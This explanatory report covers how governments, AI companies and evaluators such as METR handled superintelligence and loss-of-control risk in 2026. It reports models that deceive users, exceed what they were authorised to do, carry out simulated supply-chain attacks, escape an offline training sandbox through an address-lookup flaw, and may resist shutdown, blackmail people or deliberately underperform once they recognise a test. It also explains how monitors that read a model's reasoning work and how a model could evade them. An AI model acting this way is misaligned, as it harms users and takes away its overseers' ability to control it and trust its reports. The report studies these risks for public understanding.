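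On 29 September the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" that month. He then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force is to carry out the accord with six frontier developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

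The order told agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and kept the same programmes. Guidance for the Marine Corps confirms that the new term covers the same technologies and leaves the rules unchanged (The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026)). Officials did not adopt these names out of a belief that AI had surpassed people. A search of American defence documents for "super intelligence" will now return logistics software, so the number of mentions does not measure concern about AI that far exceeds human ability.

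### NATO and China

NATO's members adopted an AI strategy in October 2021, with six principles for responsible use, and revised it in 2024. The principle most relevant to loss of control, "governability", requires that people can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is a sensible rule for a faulty drone, but it does not cover a system that hides its behaviour or prevents its operators from switching it off.

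China has taken a similar position on weapons. In a paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations arms conference in December 2021, it called on states to keep weapons under human control and ensure people can halt them at any time. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden also agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like Britain's promise of human political control, their agreement does not rule out AI in the systems that warn of an attack.

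China's civilian security documents go much further. The AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024, includes the risk that future AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humanity. That is close to Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, and more explicit than anything in section 1535. A second version in 2025 made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. But the framework is guidance from a standards body, and it does not show that Chinese commanders share the concern or that the armed forces have slowed any project because of it.

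### How fear of a rival weakens caution

Hours before Xi arrived in the United States in September 2026, Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development. He accepted that the technology had risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reports. Air Force secretary Troy Meink called AI a race that the country must not lose, according to the Hungarian report *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* in Népszava. In the same report, Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the Pentagon is very good at assessing risks but has avoided assessing those of AI.

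Officials can reason this way even if they take loss of control seriously. Suppose a government rates losing control of AI at 100 units of harm and a rival's victory at 10. It thinks a careful programme has a 2 per cent chance of losing control and a hurried one 5 per cent. If the rival keeps hurrying, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning against the careful programme and 20 per cent against the hurried one. The expected harm is 8 units for the careful programme (0.02 × 100 + 0.6 × 10) and 7 for the hurried one (0.05 × 100 + 0.2 × 10). The government therefore hurries, although it believes this more than doubles the risk of losing control. If the rival slowed down too and its chance of winning stayed at 20 per cent, the careful programme's expected harm would be 4 units, and both countries would be better off.

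If a careless rival builds the system first and loses control of it, the careful country suffers too. One side's caution therefore improves safety less than these numbers suggest.

But the conclusion depends on the risk being small. If the careful programme had a 20 per cent chance of losing control and the hurried one 50 per cent, their expected harms would be 26 and 52 units respectively, and the government should be careful whatever its rival did. Two officials who fear China equally can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how likely AI is to escape control. Lord Browne's argument that no state gains from a technology nobody can control depends on the risk being high, while Stanley's makes more sense if it is low.

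Stanley's objection also applies only to a unilateral slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill that week to pause advanced AI development, had called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause. Like the AI companies, the two countries would need ways to check on each other. In his March letter, Banks asked how the United States could detect secret Chinese data centres from their power use, cooling and chip supplies. He wanted to avoid a surprise from a rival, but inspectors would need much the same methods to check that both countries had slowed down.

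## What do AI companies say about the risk, and what have they promised?

Pentagon officials say they must hurry because China might otherwise get ahead. Several AI companies similarly say they exist because somebody will build advanced AI, and it should be somebody careful.

### How worry became a reason to found a company

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In an interview posted on LessWrong the next year, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction soon after it reached human level, he said that it was maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, and that nobody had a good estimate.

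Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In an email to Elon Musk that May, which a lawsuit later made public, he said that people almost certainly could not stop its development, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

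According to Lawfare, Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it did not take AI's downsides seriously enough, and he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet". It believes that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, but that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the front. Amodei (2023) also told the US Senate that the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI, which a leading company is well placed to study.

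Altman distrusted Google, Amodei distrusted OpenAI, and Musk distrusted both by the time he founded xAI in 2023. Each of them added a competitor to the race he was worried about. A new company reduces the risk only if it makes its rivals more careful by enough to outweigh the danger of making them faster.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic has encouraged other companies to adopt its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this "Race to the Top" works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that if even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate, getting others to copy them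 does little to make up for a faster race to superintelligence.

### Where each company stands

Anthropic's leaders are the most explicit about the danger. In September 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. He was including severe misuse and the destabilising of society, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he warned in January 2026 that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage. In June 2026 he called for a law requiring outside experts to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He compared this to aircraft inspection, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads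 like a Cold War playbook*.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Its leaders now speak mainly about human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They thought every frontier developer should make the same commitment.

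Google DeepMind's researchers set out their approach to AGI safety in a paper in April 2025. They named existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of the severe harm they wanted to prevent, and focused on misuse and misalignment.

Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. When he founded xAI, he argued that a sufficiently curious AI would preserve humanity because people are interesting. That is a hope about the AI's values, and scientists often destroy things they find interesting. xAI's August 2025 safety framework did address loss of control. One of its measures requires models to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure, but a model could meet that requirement and still be far too dishonest to rely on.

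Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control. Microsoft's February 2025 framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that can do expert work without supervision.

Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, covered only the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", but did not say what they were.

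Nvidia's Jensen Huang comes closest to rejecting the concern. In a January 2026 podcast, he complained that end-of-the-world talk was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. Nvidia mostly sells chips to the other companies, so it has less need for a position on how to control a superintelligence.

Chinese developers also differ. In July 2025, the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The framework treats loss of control as a separate category of risk, with "red lines" that developers should never cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

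Despite these differences, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Huang could sign the accord without accepting that AI might kill everyone, since a company also needs such controls to stop its models from hacking its customers.

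### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic made public the document an American company must file before it sells shares on a stock exchange. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It warned that models might "resist shutdown" or try to blackmail people into keeping them running, and that models built with the help of AI might inherit flaws that people would struggle to detect. Anthropic also admitted that it makes judgement calls about which models are safe to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards are adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

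These warnings are in the section on "risk factors", where American law requires a company to describe anything important that makes its shares risky. If the company leaves something out and the shares fall because of it, shareholders can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. They have a much weaker case if the company disclosed the danger. Lawyers therefore include almost everything, from the loss of key staff to new regulations. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. A company can list a risk without giving a probability or thinking it likely.

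Anthropic would have found this risk hard to omit, because Evan Hubinger had publicly warned of extinction only the month before. The State of AI pointed out at the time that Anthropic's officers and directors would soon have to sign a filing on the same subject. After Hubinger's statement, a careful lawyer would have wanted the warning in the filing even if every director thought he was wrong.

The law also affects how a company describes a danger. Anthropic told investors that if its models developed too quickly for its safety measures, this might lead to accidents, regulation or damage to its reputation, which "could adversely affect our business" (quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that in October Anthropic disclosed a delay in training its next model among the risks to investors,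 then in November presented the delay to the public as an example of responsible behaviour.

The filing is still weak evidence that Anthropic means what it says. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had the same legal duties, but its risk factors took up 38 pages and Anthropic's took up 93. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* relays a Reuters report that few companies, if any, had previously suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. The more specific admissions deserve more weight than the general warning. Anthropic conceded, for instance, that models may detect when it is testing them, which is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This admission describes its present methods and makes its product look worse.

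Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This legally allows the directors to choose safety over profit but does not require them to.

### How a safety framework works

The companies make their most detailed promises in their safety frameworks. Under these frameworks, a developer describes a dangerous capability, tests its models for signs of it, and commits to certain safeguards if the tests find it. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

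Later that May, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, and Nvidia joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Taken literally, this is a promise to stop, but each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable and whether its systems pose them.

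Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, shows how the process can apply to loss of control:

1. **Threshold.** A model understands its own situation well enough, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control.
2. **Test.** Mary Phuong and her colleagues at Google DeepMind developed 16 tests for this purpose. Five measure whether a model can get around oversight, and 11 measure how much it knows about itself and its surroundings.
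3. **Safeguard.** If a model reaches the threshold, an automated monitor reads the reasoning it writes down before acting and looks for signs of plotting.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning helps only as long as the model has to write out a plan to carry it out. Google DeepMind therefore set a higher threshold for models that could undermine control even with such a monitor in place, but its researchers were still working on safeguards for that level. Altman and Brockman say models have already become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

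Tests can also miss the threshold, since a model that can evade oversight may recognise them and do badly on purpose.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Each developer still writes its own framework, though. thezvi points out that Anthropic has its own policy, separate from the document it wrote to comply with the Californian law.

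### Amodei's plan to slow down

By autumn 2026, the heads of the leading companies wanted more than safeguards for individual models. In July, Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, as long as this did not look like collusion or an attempt to capture regulators (The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei thought a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than those, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

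Amodei disagreed that developers should have slowed down in 2023. He argued that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so using them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed an extra year or two would be very useful now that researchers have models worth studying. He wanted each company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies to agree on common limits, and governments to seek agreement with China. Altman said he agreed about the need to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

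On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
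3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, says the fifth principle would let the government stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Amodei also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules.

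Amodei's most direct answer to recursive self-improvement is the waiting period, which he suggests should last 60 to 90 days. If developers have to wait 90 days before using each model to help build the next, there can be at most about four rounds of improvement a year, however fast the research goes. Anthropic has said it will try a wait of 14 days, which would allow up to 26 rounds. Neither rule limits how much a model improves in one round. The legal version would also apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

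Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he thinks its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei explains neither why he believes companies can build it safely nor how he would discover that he was wrong, and asks whether he would support a pause that included every country. Representative Greg Casar, who with Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, answered that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

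### Agreed limits, and how to measure them

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise each limit only after showing they have sufficient safeguards. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks very small, but Altman and Brockman argue that humans may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding.

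Such limits need a measure that works for every company's models. Laws have often used the amount of computing used in training, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well they predict text after pretraining. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, the model gives the correct token some probability *p*. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better for both. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which, assuming natural logarithms, means it gave the correct token a (geometric)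 average probability of about 37 per cent. The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be.

He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a specific monitoring milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's reasoning. He acknowledges that companies use different test data, that perplexity does not correspond to any useful task or capture progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score.

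Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but thought that progress after pretraining was a much bigger problem than Pachocki had allowed. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally:

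| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* makes a similar point about OpenAI's published curve, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 despite the nearly three years between them.

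Kaplan also thinks that companies could cheat. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, with almost no downside. A limit on pretraining alone would also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

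Kaplan's table is mainly evidence against using perplexity alone, which nobody had suggested. Pachocki had proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan's point about cheating is harder to answer, because a shared limit is useful only if rivals trust each other's numbers. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but a model that recognises that it is being tested could distort the first two.

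PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Microsoft's AI chief doubts that different companies' scores are directly comparable. It also notes that Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date, so OpenAI has not yet committed to stopping at any point on its own scale.

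## Have the companies acted on what they say?

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a leading model in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. Refusing to sell a trained model is an expensive way to show concern, because the company has already spent most of what the model costs.

### Models kept from customers

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. The model had improved at persisting with hard tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to choose between this persistence and ensuring that the model did nothing unsafe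 or unauthorised.

The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse in two safety evaluations. The article didn't identify them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out, so outsiders cannot check how bad the results were. OpenAI's account is easier to believe because Astra, which it had already released, showed a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in a simulation.

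The decision was a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it first seemed. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, apart from any concern about extinction, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product. The episode is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release at OpenAI, but weak evidence that the company would give up a model its customers were happy with.

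OpenAI also interrupted training, which is closer to the main concern. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 20 September an agent in training that was supposed to work offline contacted a public chatbot by exploiting a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. A monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped all training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. These pauses were sacrifices, but each followed an accident that would have embarrassed any company.

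Anthropic held its model back for longer. It had Mythos-class models in February 2026, but until June it offered them only to selected partners, for defence against cyberattacks. In a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that selling them to everyone would have made more economic sense, and that Anthropic probably sacrificed a large part of a several-month lead. He also cites filters against biological weapons that are strict enough to block legitimate biologists, which leads competitors to advertise their own models as more permissive. thezvi agrees that such decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but suspects that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice.

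Both of Amodei's examples concern misuse. Withholding a model from customers protects the public from hackers, but it does nothing about recursive self-improvement if the company's own researchers use it to build the next one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

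### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety framework a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. It also calls for a risk report every three to six months and gives senior leaders and the board a chance to veto large advances in capability.

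thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time, and says the company broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network set a test for the new version. If Anthropic asks for rules for the whole industry and does not follow them itself while it is in front, he argued, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

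Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is the most damaging part of its record. Such a promise matters only when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached. The company's best excuse is that it would be dishonest to leave in place a promise it no longer expected to keep. That is true, but using this excuse means conceding the critics' main point, that competition has made Anthropic less willing to stop.

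Anthropic's spending also suggested little restraint. Calvin's complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, and heavy use of computing to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business and predated his 12 September call for a slowdown. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month and finished training another internal model in September or October. Days before the call, Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* had quoted the company as saying it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei had asked for all developers to slow down together, so Anthropic's continued development did not strictly break his word.

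### Letting outsiders look

Outsiders need access to a company to judge whether it is being careful. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models and assesses their risks, has had the most. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and METR and another research group later did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both attempts uncovered new vulnerabilities. Inviting these tests suggests that the two companies care about more than appearances.

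On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have company computers, office space and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Amodei had compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

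*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few people, and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it free use of their models. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs supported the access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because reading the documents alone would take up most of their time. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the access the best news he had seen all week.

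A bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings. Until a law gives evaluators at AI companies similar protection, their presence is evidence only of a company's current attitude, and the company may not want them there when they are most needed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks its models pose. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed at the time. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk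 Report* highlights other incidents, including AI agents that had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and a training run in which Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic volunteered most of this information, which a company that only wanted to look safe would have left out.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about the risks of automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then examined the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

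That reason will weaken as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or censored the review but did neither.

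By November, four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using unpublished data and interviews with staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. METR warned that the tests may exaggerate progress because they favour tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to the employees' claim of a twelvefold gain, because individual productivity is not the same as the company's productivity.

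Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the full reply). Both reasons are plausible, but either would lead to the same redactions, so readers cannot tell from the redactions which mattered more to Anthropic.

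METR could still publish conclusions that Anthropic may not have liked. It said the company's public report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold in Anthropic's framework that is meant to give early warning of accelerated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic had crossed it.

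Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. Its framework counts a speed-up that the company observes or expects, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. This was candid, since a company could easily have cited the uncertainty in METR's figures as a reason to wait. But the announcement obliged Anthropic to do much less than it might have a year earlier, because in February the company had removed its commitment to pause.

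### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they worried that communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

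Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might share something confidential with an evaluator for good reasons and still break a rule. OpenAI did not cut off METR, and METR published the results of its test of the company's monitoring less than two weeks after the announcement. thezvi still counts the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI's safety culture is in trouble. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without knowing what the researchers disclosed and whether OpenAI has punished similar breaches that had nothing to do with safety. Either way, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs now have a reason to say less to evaluators, who depend on what employees tell them.

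### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". It accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories, and the center reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

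Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists among the statement's signatories the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival company xAI. Some signatories want AI to advance faster and may have signed because they resent Anthropic's support for regulation, while others want it to advance more slowly and may have signed because they think the company is hypocritical. The list therefore shows that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but not that they agree on what a safe company would do. The statement also doesn't claim that Anthropic's competitors are safer.

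Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who also signed, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting to investors that it gave them a competitive advantage. The share filing partly supports his accusation, since Anthropic described in it a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

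Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, and no detailed answer to the statement is known. The closest is Amodei's earlier reply to Calvin, who had made several of the same charges. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including a draft federal bill and a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration. He thought the company's expensive decisions in favour of safety far outweighed the charges Calvin listed.

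The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken bills in California and New York, but Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. They may be referring to different bills or clauses.

### The argument that somebody worse would win

Amodei's main defence is that Anthropic can raise industry standards only if it is at the front. After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". If it stopped alone, the argument goes, less careful companies would build the same systems a little later, and Anthropic would have no influence over how they did it.

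The argument assumes, first, that somebody will build the technology anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "inevitable". But a leading company that says so also helps to make it true by raising money, training researchers and showing rivals what is possible. The commentator Liron Shapira, quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), argues that a safety-minded developer makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

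Whether a careful company lowers the risk by joining the race depends on how much the competition makes companies hurry and how much its rivals copy its safeguards, as an invented example shows. Suppose that if the careful company stays out, its rival will build superintelligence with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it has an even chance of finishing first, and its own system would carry a 10 per cent risk. The overall risk falls to 15 per cent (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20). But if the competition makes both companies hurry, and this adds 6 percentage points to each risk, the total is 21 per cent, and joining has raised the risk. If the rival then copies enough of the careful company's safeguards to cut its own risk from 26 per cent to 18, the total falls to 17 per cent, which is lower than if the careful company had stayed out. Amodei and his critics disagree mostly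 about the size of these two effects, which nobody has measured.

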